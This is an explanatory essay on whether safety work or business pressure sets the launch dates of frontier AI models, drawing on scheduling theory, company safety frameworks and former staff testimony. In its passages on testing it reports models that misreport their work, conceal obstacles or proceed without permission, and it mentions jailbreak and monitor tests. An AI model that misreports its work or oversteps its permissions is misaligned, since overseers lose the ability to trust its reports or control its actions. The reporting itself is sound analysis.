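# Does Safety Work Ever Decide When a Frontier AI Model Is Launched?

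## What it means for safety work to set a launch date

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models at the time its developer builds it. Companies that make these models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, say they launch a new one only after finishing the safety work. Some departing staff have said that managers set the launch date first and safety work has to fit into the time left. When the researcher Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he made the broader complaint that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A third view is that the date depends mostly on how well the model performs, when the company has enough computers to run it, and what its rivals are about to launch.

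Safety work means everything a developer does to find and reduce a model's dangers before launch, including tests, safeguards, fixes to the model's behaviour and security measures. The launch date is the day the model becomes available to the general public or to paying customers at large. The dispute is partly about what companies care about, but much of it is about scheduling, and the scheduling questions have fairly exact answers. A company that cares a lot about safety could still launch on a date that its safety work did not affect, and a careless company could lose two months to a safety problem it only looked for at the end.

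### From training to launch

In pretraining, the main stage of training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous body of data. Later training makes the model useful to people. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Some safety work happens as early as these stages. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day the company launched GPT-6 Astra, attributes the model's better alignment (roughly, how closely it does what people want) to changes throughout training, from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning.

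Training produces many saved versions of a model. Full safety testing can begin once the developer picks one as the release candidate, the version it proposes to launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on its safety tests, shows how much this can involve. It covers tests of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its trained refusals), instructions hidden in material the model reads, conversations about mental health, deception, and how well a monitor can follow the model's reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute and the firm Apollo Research contributed outside evaluations. OpenAI also measures dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, published rules that tie capability levels to required safeguards. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level in cybersecurity.

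Safeguards limit the harm a model can do once people are using it. For its earlier GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI described systems that scan certain conversations and block unsafe output as the model produces it, and others that look for suspicious patterns across many conversations. Staff have to build these systems and check that they work with the new model, while other teams find the computers to run it and do the product work of setting prices, fitting the model into apps and writing documentation.

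The stages overlap a good deal. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on each new model, so part of the test suite exists before the candidate does. The company also put Astra through an alignment evaluation that could block it from internal use, well ahead of any public launch. A gate is a condition like this one that a developer says a model must meet before release, and one model may face several. The launch itself can also happen in stages, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, so anyone who wants a single date has to choose which stage counts.

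### Binding constraint, slack and critical path

Project managers have used the terms "critical path" and "slack" for decades. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, teaches its auditors to look for both in a schedule. GAO's *Ten Best Practices* defines the critical path as the path of longest duration through the sequence of activities. Its length determines the earliest possible finish date. Slack, or "total float", is how long an activity can be delayed without delaying the finish date. A binding constraint is the work that sets the launch date, so finishing it sooner would bring the launch forward.

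In a hypothetical launch, training produces a release candidate in week 8, and safety testing then takes three weeks, ending in week 11. A second team starts acquiring the computers that will serve the model in week 0. Agreeing a contract takes four weeks, delivery six and installation two, so the computers are ready in week 12. A third team also starts in week 0 and takes ten weeks to build a misuse classifier, a program that checks requests or answers and blocks those that appear harmful. The model launches in week 12, when the last of these tasks is finished.

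The classifier is the longest single task in this schedule, but it does not determine the launch date, because it runs alongside everything else and finishes with two weeks to spare. The critical path is the contract, the delivery and the installation, three shorter tasks that must be done in sequence and take twelve weeks in total.

Safety testing has one week of slack. If the company halves the tests, they end in the middle of week 10 and the launch date doesn't change. Testing may still be compulsory. Suppose the company enforces a gate, "no launch before testing is complete". If the tests had run to week 14, the company would have delayed the launch, but in this launch the gate has no effect on the date. People on both sides of the dispute tend to confuse a required task with a binding one, meaning one that determines the launch date.

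If the tests find a fault that takes four weeks to fix and one more to retest, the launch moves to week 16. Safety work then delays the launch by four weeks, because the computers were ready in week 12. Halving the length of the original tests would now bring the launch forward by a week and a half, provided the shorter tests still caught the fault.

Or suppose that the chief executive has promised the model for week 9 and has borrowed computers from another project to serve it. Testing shrinks to one week, because three weeks of tests would have ended two weeks after the promised date. Schedulers call such an overrun negative float, and GAO's *A Process for Creating and Maintaining Reliable Schedules* calls for planners to examine and justify any fixed date that produces it. Here the date determines the amount of testing, rather than the other way around.

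| Version of the schedule | Safety work ends | Computers ready | Launch | What set the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests find nothing | Week 11 | Week 12 | Week 12 | Computing capacity |
| Tests halved, find nothing | Middle of week 10 | Week 12 | Week 12 | Computing capacity |
| Tests find a fault, team repairs it | Week 16 | Week 12 | Week 16 | Safety work, by four weeks |
| Launch promised for week 9 | Cut off in week 9 | Week 9 (borrowed) | Week 9 | The promise |

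In a real launch, nobody knows which row of the table applies until the tests run. If one model in four has a fault of this size, safety work sets the date in a quarter of launches and the average launch comes in week 13. A plan that assumes every test goes well will make safety work appear to have a week to spare. GAO recommends simulating a schedule with its risks included for much the same reason.

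Even when a launch date is fixed in advance, safety work may have helped to set it months before anyone announced it. Planners may have chosen week 12 by asking the safety team how long it needed and adding a week. An employee who joined later would see only the deadline.

Planning Planet's *M07-7 Calculating Float and the Critical Path* points out that the standard calculation of a critical path ignores limits on resources, and AI developers are always short of chips. Later training, safety tests and paying customers may all compete for the same machines. OpenAI wrote that it monitors all of Astra's tool use in external deployment for misaligned behaviour, "with significant compute cost". If similar monitoring meant buying more machines for the invented model, and they arrived a week late, the launch would slip to week 13. The project log would list computing capacity as the cause, even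 though safety work accounted for a fair share of the delay. The reverse can also happen, when testers wait for chips that a training run is using and the delay is logged as slow safety work.

### Testing and the repairs it prompts

Safety testing measures what a model can do and tends to do. Repair is the work of fixing whatever someone finds unacceptable in the results. Companies often mention the two together (OpenAI's overview refers to "jailbreak testing and remediation"), but they affect a schedule quite differently. A team can set aside three weeks for tests in advance, but it can't plan how long it will take to fix a fault it hasn't found. In the invented schedule, testing takes three weeks whether or not the launch slips, and the four-week repair causes most of the delay.

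A bad result also leaves the developer to choose whether to repair the model, launch it as it is, or drop it. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's report on two models the company launched in November 2026. The report shows the first two responses. OpenAI found that the models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, and adjusted what they would refuse. It also found them more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and launched them with that tendency documented. Testing was required in both cases, but we can't tell from either result whether the launch date moved, because an adjustment to refusals might take an afternoon or a month.

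The second of those findings is hard to classify because it concerns both safety and product quality. Suppose a model is asked to repair some software, doesn't run the tests, and reports that it did. This is a safety problem because people who supervise AI systems rely on what the systems report, and a model that conceals small failures could conceal large ones. It is also a product defect because customers don't want to pay for a coding assistant that lies about its work. Even a company with no interest in safety might hold the model back until it stopped lying.

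OpenAI classes this behaviour as an alignment problem. The GPT-6 Astra card has a section on "Coding Deception", and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception". A similar fault contributed to the company's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the need to keep a model within scope while "avoiding laziness", terms a product manager could equally use.

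Such a fault is still a safety matter even though customers dislike it too. But a delay over it is weaker evidence about a company's priorities than a delay over something customers would never notice, such as reasoning that is harder to monitor. It is cleanest to count both kinds of delay as safety work setting the date, and to record how many involve faults that customers also dislike. If every known safety delay involved a fault that also made the product worse, that would be a reason to doubt that safety alone could delay a launch.

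### Four outcomes that people call safety delays

In the simplest case, the same model launches later than it would have without safety work. This is the only case in which it makes straightforward sense to ask how many weeks safety work added.

In a restricted launch, the developer gives the model to some users and withholds it from the rest. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos, offering it only to approved organisations, as Kobie notes. Those organisations may have received it on the day the company first planned, while everyone else had no launch date and might never get one. A restriction shows that safety concerns affected who got the model, but not whether they changed the launch date.

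A cancelled model never launches, but news reports don't reliably distinguish cancellations from delays. Beaumont (2026) called OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra a delay in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Euronews (2026) called it a postponement in *OpenAI postpones release of latest AI model over security concerns*, and Gangwar (2026) called it a cancellation in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*. Zeff, whose newspaper broke the story, wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would work on the safety of future models instead, so "cancelled" fits best. Still, customers expecting the next Astra in October got GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Safety work therefore prevented the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra and may have delayed the product line by a few weeks, though calculating the delay would require knowing when GPT-6.2 would have appeared anyway.

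The last outcome, a pause in training, is the easiest to misread. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A passage from it, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), delays pretraining of the company's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) also described a delay in training. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described it as a pause in releases.

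These are different events, as the invented schedule shows. If training starts six weeks late, the candidate arrives in week 14 and testing ends in week 17. The launch slips five weeks, from week 12 to week 17, rather than six, because testing had a week of slack. If the computers had not been due until week 18 anyway, the six-week pause would not have delayed the launch. One reader of StanislavKrym's post raised a similar doubt about the real case, asking whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later training anyway.

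A pause in training also does not affect models that have already been trained. Beaumont reported that OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models in the week before it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Gangwar, it launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna that same week.

### Never, sometimes and normally

With these distinctions in place, the title question splits into three claims of very different strength.

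The claim that safety work never decides a launch date implies that finishing the safety work sooner would not have made any launch so far earlier, either because the work had time to spare or because the date was set first. A single well-documented exception refutes this. The natural defence is that the supposed exceptions had another cause, such as a shortage of chips or a fault that would have hurt sales. This is why the model that misreports its own work matters more than its share of cases would suggest.

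The claim that safety work "sometimes" sets a launch date is true if safety work was the binding constraint on just one launch. It is by far the easiest claim to establish, but it is rather uninformative without saying how often safety work moves a launch and by how many weeks. It is true of a safety team that has moved one launch by three days and of a team that moves every third launch by two months.

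Safety work "normally" sets the launch date only if it lies on the critical path in most launches, including routine ones. Famous delays can't show this, because companies have reasons to announce that they held a model back for safety and hardly any reason to announce that testing finished with a week to spare. Zeff called the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety, which fits "sometimes" better than "normally". But this is fairly weak evidence against "normally", because the press would probably never report a fix that delayed an unannounced launch by two weeks.

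The developers say they launch only once safety work is finished, which is compatible with all three claims. The statement is true of the invented model's launch in week 12, when the computers set the date, and in week 16, when the repair did. Some departing staff describe a launch like the one in week 9. If they are right about one launch, safety work did not set its date, and whether the same is true of other launches depends on how typical that one was.

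## Developers say no model ships until safety conditions are met

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published rules for deciding whether a powerful model is safe enough to release, and their claim to put safety before the launch date rests mainly on these documents. OpenAI (2024) made the claim most plainly that May, in a list of ten safety practices for a summit in Seoul. It said it would not release a new model that scored above "Medium" on its risk scale until it had added enough protection to bring the score back to "Medium". An internal Safety Advisory Group would make recommendations, company leaders would decide, and the board would oversee them.

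OpenAI has since replaced that rule, and Anthropic has withdrawn the strictest part of its own.

### The gates as written

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas in which a model could contribute to severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI defines a "High" and a "Critical" level of capability for each area. For biological and chemical weapons, a model is High if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and Critical if, for example, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

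Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release goes through automated tests for these capabilities. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report, and the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or whether to ask first for evidence that takes longer to gather, such as laboratory studies or red-teaming by human experts. If safeguards are needed, staff write a second report on the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, and how well that protection works. They have to show that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evaluation, or recommend stronger safeguards. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

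The group only advises. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them, because the framework gives the group no power to "filibuster". The board may reverse the decision.

In September 2024 OpenAI made the board's Safety and Security Committee an independent oversight body that could join the full board in delaying a launch until the company addressed safety concerns. The 2025 framework is vaguer about the committee, which can review decisions and demand reports, while the board has the power to reverse decisions. But the committee seems to have kept its authority to stop a launch. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced terms that allow the committee to halt a release even if it would be permitted under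 the company's own risk thresholds.

All of this depends on having people to do the assessments. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July now requires the company to publish its main safety document, the Risk Report, every three to six months rather than with each release. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly available models. A model significantly more capable than those already analysed still needs its own published risk analysis. The policy also still has some fixed requirements. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep protections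 at least as strong as its existing ones, including classifiers and controls on who may bypass them.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk report is adequate and what the company may therefore develop or release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the company's directors. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Outside reviewers must examine some reports, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, but the policy does not require Anthropic to delay a launch until they do.

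The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is closer to OpenAI's. The company defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without adequate protection. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, an argument that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body must find the case adequate before the model's general release.

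### Why such rules might bind

One thing that discourages the companies from ignoring these rules, which they wrote for themselves, is that many people would notice. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, accepts anonymous reports of suspected breaches, and promises not to use non-disparagement contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI's employees may ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. A chief executive who overruled the advisory group would have to expect colleagues to find out and some of them to leave.

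Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but also thinks that responsible practices help with hiring. By Amodei's account, many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, and rivals became much more interested in that practice after losing a few candidates over it. Amodei says that customers sometimes respond in a similar way. These claims come from someone with an interest in the answer, but the mechanism is plausible in an industry where a few hundred researchers can choose among employers.

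California also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet that law and the European Union's code of practice, bars the company from deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until it has added enough protection. OpenAI must also document why it considers the risk acceptable. The fine is very small next to the revenue from a frontier model, so the threat of having to defend that document in court probably matters more. Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate documents and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

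A safety condition that works might never delay a launch. OpenAI has committed to start work on safeguards as soon as a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. It expects that most launches may need few new safeguards, because it can reuse those built for earlier models. If its forecasts are good, a safeguard such as a misuse classifier will be ready before the release candidate. Safety work would then cause no delay, even though the company might never have built the classifier without the condition. Fire regulations similarly delay few building openings, because architects include fire doors in the first drawings.

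Delays caused by safety checks would be even harder to see if the checks came earlier in development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes containing models in isolated environments during research and testing their alignment at the stage of internal use. A fault found then may delay the model by a month, but if the company has not yet set a launch date, the delay won't show up as a missed one.

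On-time launches don't show whether a developer would hold back a model that failed its safety conditions, but a long enough run of them should make us suspicious. Suppose that even a well-planned launch has a one in ten chance of turning up a safety problem that can't be fixed without a delay. Twenty launches in a row without a safety delay would then happen about 12% of the time (0.9 to the power of 20). If the chance is one in four, the figure falls to about 0.3%. A developer with such a record is either leaving very generous margins in its schedule, which means it has been planning later launches for the sake of safety, or running a process that rarely stops a launch.

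When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it explained that it was releasing models more often and needed automated tests suited to "a faster cadence of model deployment", with periodic deeper studies to validate them. This could be the good planning that the argument describes, or it could mean that OpenAI chose its tests to fit the release schedule. To tell which, we would need to know how often the deeper studies find something that the automated tests missed.

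### A condition without a duration

None of these rules specifies how long safety work must take before a launch. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4, but its current framework would allow testing of any length if the chief executive was satisfied with the result. In the 2024 list, OpenAI promised additional time for safety testing before major launches, without saying how much, but the 2025 framework has no equivalent promise.

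Developers have good reasons not to set a fixed waiting period before launch. It would delay a harmless update as long as a dangerous model, and a team that had waited it out might feel entitled to launch with a fault unrepaired. In August 2026, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, made a related point about slowing AI development. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, she argued that companies need to give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than observe a fixed delay.

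Anthropic's early policy required the company to repeat its capability evaluations every three months, though this interval did not apply to model launches. Anthropic (2026) reports that the company finished a round three days late in 2024, and that the delay gave staff time to improve the tests. The company then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The extension was probably sensible, and three days is a trivial overrun, but the company did change its own deadline when it conflicted with the work.

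Because the rules set no duration, much depends on the developer, who judges whether the condition is met. OpenAI's framework uses the phrase "sufficiently minimize" without specifying how unlikely severe harm must be before a model may launch, although staff set a standard of effectiveness for each safeguard. The advisory group is also supposed to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". A group that follows this instruction will prefer a one-week fix to a two-month one if it thinks the shorter one is adequate.

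Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is no easier. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and took more subjective judgement than it would like. When the evidence is this uncertain, a company has an obvious reason to conclude that a model hasn't crossed a threshold, because crossing one brings expensive obligations. To address this, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 despite its finding, and OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not show that they hadn't.

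OpenAI had not finished setting the safety conditions for its highest risk level, Critical, when it first needed them. Its 2025 framework calls for a halt to the development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet specified any. OpenAI expected to update the framework before a model reached that level. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the company was slowing Astra's development, as the framework required, so the framework had some effect. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced the model's Critical rating in September, still linked to the 2025 version. OpenAI was writing the condition while trying to meet it, and in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) it promised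 to revise the framework.

A company can also change its rules whenever it likes. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Some changes tightened the policy. In April 2026, for example, the trust gained the power to call for an outside review of a Risk Report. Anthropic's board has to approve each change and the company publishes a log of them, which makes it difficult to weaken the policy unnoticed, but the company can still weaken it openly, as it did in February.

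### If a rival goes first

OpenAI's 2025 framework says the company may lower its safety requirements in a risk area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that its own precautions would then achieve less, because the danger would already exist. It must first judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism.

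The conditions are stricter than a short summary suggests. The clause requires OpenAI to announce what it is doing, so a company that wanted an excuse to rush could find an easier one. But the advisory group already considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework does not require an announcement for that. Rivals can therefore influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI invoking the clause.

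The clause also means that a rival's launch can change a release date by changing the safety requirements. For example, OpenAI might need until week 14 to build a classifier to its usual standard, but only until week 12 to build a weaker one. If a competitor released a dangerous model and OpenAI relaxed its standard in response, it could launch two weeks earlier. OpenAI could then correctly report that it had met every safety condition, even though the competitor's launch had changed those conditions.

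Anthropic's original policy went further. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this commitment when it completely rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. It argues that the risk to society depends on every developer, so if one careful company stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would determine how fast the technology advanced. The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates the measures it will take regardless of its rivals from those it recommends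 for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations on its own.

An appendix still contains some commitments to delay. The first two in the table apply only to a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Does Anthropic commit to delay? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | Yes, until it can make a strong safety argument or loses its lead |
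| Every rival that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument | Yes, until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A rival adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Not necessarily, but it will make a significant effort to match it |
| Rivals are close and at least one of them is careless | No commitment |

The policy does not explicitly cover the situation in the last row, so that entry is inferred from the wording of the others. Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for the rewrite, and it is the one in which a promise to pause would put the company at the greatest disadvantage. The serious criticism of the change is that a commitment that lapses when competitors are close and careless does not limit a race, because those are the conditions of a race.

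Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, though. If the company would have abandoned its promise under pressure, the promise was giving people false reassurance and they are better off without it. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, and in November it delayed training its next model, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei presented the company's steps as voluntary. A developer can evidently slow down without a rule requiring it to, and may drop a rule under pressure, so the written rules are a rather poor guide to what it will do.

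### What the rules can establish about dates

The rules fix, at most, the order of events. If OpenAI followed its framework for a given launch, staff had tested the model for dangerous capabilities and the chief executive had accepted the remaining risk before the public got access. Readers can't tell from the rules how long either step took, or whether the rest of the company was waiting for it. Even the invented launch in week 9, where the company cut testing from three weeks to one to meet a promised date, could comply fully, provided the automated tests fit into a week and the chief executive found the results good enough.

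For this reason, we would learn more from a breach than from compliance. If a developer launched a model before its staff had written the required reports, we could be fairly sure that the launch date had taken priority over the safety work. When staff have written all the reports, we still need to know when they finished and whether the company had already chosen the launch date.

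## Departing staff say safety work is fitted to the launch plan

Former employees of these companies might know whether launches wait for safety work to finish, and some have talked about it. Almost all of this testimony concerns OpenAI. The most quoted part is a thread Jan Leike posted on X on 17 May 2024, the day after his last day at the company.

### Jan Leike's thread

Leike ran OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. The team was looking for ways people could keep control of AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, Goldman and Kahn (2024) quote Leike as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its "core priorities for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point". SecurityWeek's *A Former OpenAI Leader Says Safety Has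 ‘Taken a Backseat’* reported that he wanted more work on preparing for the next generation of models, including on their safety and their effects on society.

Leike also complained about computing power. *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) quotes him as saying that in recent months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and "struggling for compute". When OpenAI set up the team, it promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received that share, which supports this part of his complaint. He went on to say that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

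Leike named no launch, date or skipped test in his thread, and by his account the disagreement was already an old one. The thread is easy to read as a comment on the launch of GPT-4o because OpenAI had shown that new model to the public four days earlier.

Leike also didn't work closely on launches. His Superalignment team researched systems that did not exist yet, while other staff tested the models about to be released. He knew firsthand that his team was short of chips, and he had argued with the people who could have given it more. The word "processes" may have covered release reviews, which someone so senior would have heard about, but he didn't say so. The thread is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders put products ahead of long-term safety research, but a company could do that and still delay a launch when a test went badly.

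Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. The next day, Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, wrote in a longer answer that they did not yet know when future systems would meet OpenAI's safety bar for release, and that it was fine if this delayed releases. They directly denied that dates come first, but they were writing about future systems, not the model they had launched that week.

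By the end of the month Leike had joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, to continue the same kind of research.

### Saunders on the "shipping date"

In a 2024 podcast interview reported by the Sun Journal, William Saunders said he had repeatedly seen safety work at OpenAI that was "rushed and not very solid", and that staff did it this way "in service of meeting the shipping date". If he is right, OpenAI fitted its safety work to the launch date, like the company in the invented schedule that promised a launch in week 9 and cut its tests to fit.

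*Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024), given to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024, states that he worked at OpenAI for three years as a member of its technical staff. He was on the Superalignment team, so he probably observed much of the release testing rather than doing it himself. Journalists have cited his remark alongside GPT-4o, which OpenAI tested in about a week, but he resigned in February 2024, three months before that model launched, and can't have seen that testing firsthand.

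The launch date may have allowed for the safety team's own estimate of how long its work would take. The word "rushed" makes this less likely, though people also run late on deadlines they chose themselves. We also can't tell whether more time would have changed anything. A team that rushes its tests and finds no faults may have missed a serious one, or there may have been none to find.

Tangermann reported in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth* that Saunders left because he didn't want to end up working for the "Titanic of AI". The comparison shows how worried he was, but it adds no information about launch dates.

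### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Several witnesses have described how Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 in 2022 on users of its Bing search engine in India, reportedly before the board had approved it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, described the test to the *New York Times* in June 2024. He had not taken part in it and said others had told him about the missing approval. Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, gave a similar account under oath in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to NeuronFeed, she testified that Microsoft had deployed the model in India before the board evaluated it.

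Helen Toner, by contrast, sat on OpenAI's board, which was supposed to hear about such things. Windows Central relayed a report that Altman did not tell the directors about the test, and noted that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, the test was one of the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman briefly in November 2023. Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, testified in the Musk case about how little they trusted him. They know first-hand what Altman told them, but they had to learn from others what happened in India.

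The best support for the story comes from outside this group. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a *New Yorker* investigation from April 2026, which drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. The investigation found that the test bypassed the joint board and that Microsoft ran it against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft has written that the joint board reviewed GPT-4. Both accounts can be true if the review came after the Indian test and before the worldwide launch. Semafor noted that Microsoft did not at first reveal that it had tested its chatbot in India.

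Microsoft probably gave members of the public access to a frontier model before a required safety review, apparently against OpenAI's advice. This doesn't fit the claim about OpenAI's launch dates well, because the decision was Microsoft's and a trial in one country is not a launch to the general public. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before launching it in March 2023. The episode does show that a partner could bypass the review. The directors complained about a lack of candour, since they could hardly enforce a safety condition if nobody told them when it wasn't met.

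### Later departures

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. He had most recently led a team that advised on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Fortune (2024) reported that he wanted to work with fewer constraints. He wrote that no frontier developer, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, but in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* he called recent additions to OpenAI's board steps in the right direction.

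In March 2025, Brundage criticized an account OpenAI had published of its own history, which presented its caution over GPT-2, an early language model, as mistaken. He said OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each one, and that security experts had thanked it. He thought the company was setting up a burden of proof under which people who raised concerns needed "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers"; otherwise, it would "just keep shipping" (Fortune, 2025). He was drawing an inference from a blog post, not reporting on a meeting. Under such a burden of proof, though, a company could do a lot of safety work without ever delaying a launch.

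Campbell worked on Brundage's team until OpenAI disbanded it. She testified that OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she joined and later became more like a product organisation. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI safety researcher, blamed competition among developers. According to Fortune (2025), he wrote in January 2025 that even a company that wants to be responsible faces others who can cut corners to catch up, and that "this pushes all to speed up".

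David Robinson worked more closely on launches than the other departing staff. He led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team for part of his three and a half years there and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) adds that he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. On 3 October 2026 he announced in *The Atlantic* that he had resigned. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and fails to take the care he thinks it needs. He praised his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, and blamed the culture rather than a missing rule. He thinks AI companies should copy the backups and slow planning of nuclear power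 plants.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring of models in use. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. None of this addresses the complaint about the pace of launches.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research on training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that Anthropic's staff understand the dangers but are "locked in a race to get there first". Two current Anthropic researchers publicly backed parts of what he wrote. One of them, Samuel Marks, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.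 All three were talking about whether to build such systems at all, and a company in such a race could still hold each model back until its tests were done.

Other resignations offer even less evidence about launch timing. Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent ones at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in a single week that February. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", a phrase too general to link to launch dates. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising. There is hardly any public testimony from Google DeepMind or xAI about how they choose launch dates. Their staff may be content, or they may be less inclined to speak publicly.

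### The 2026 letter on pacing the frontier

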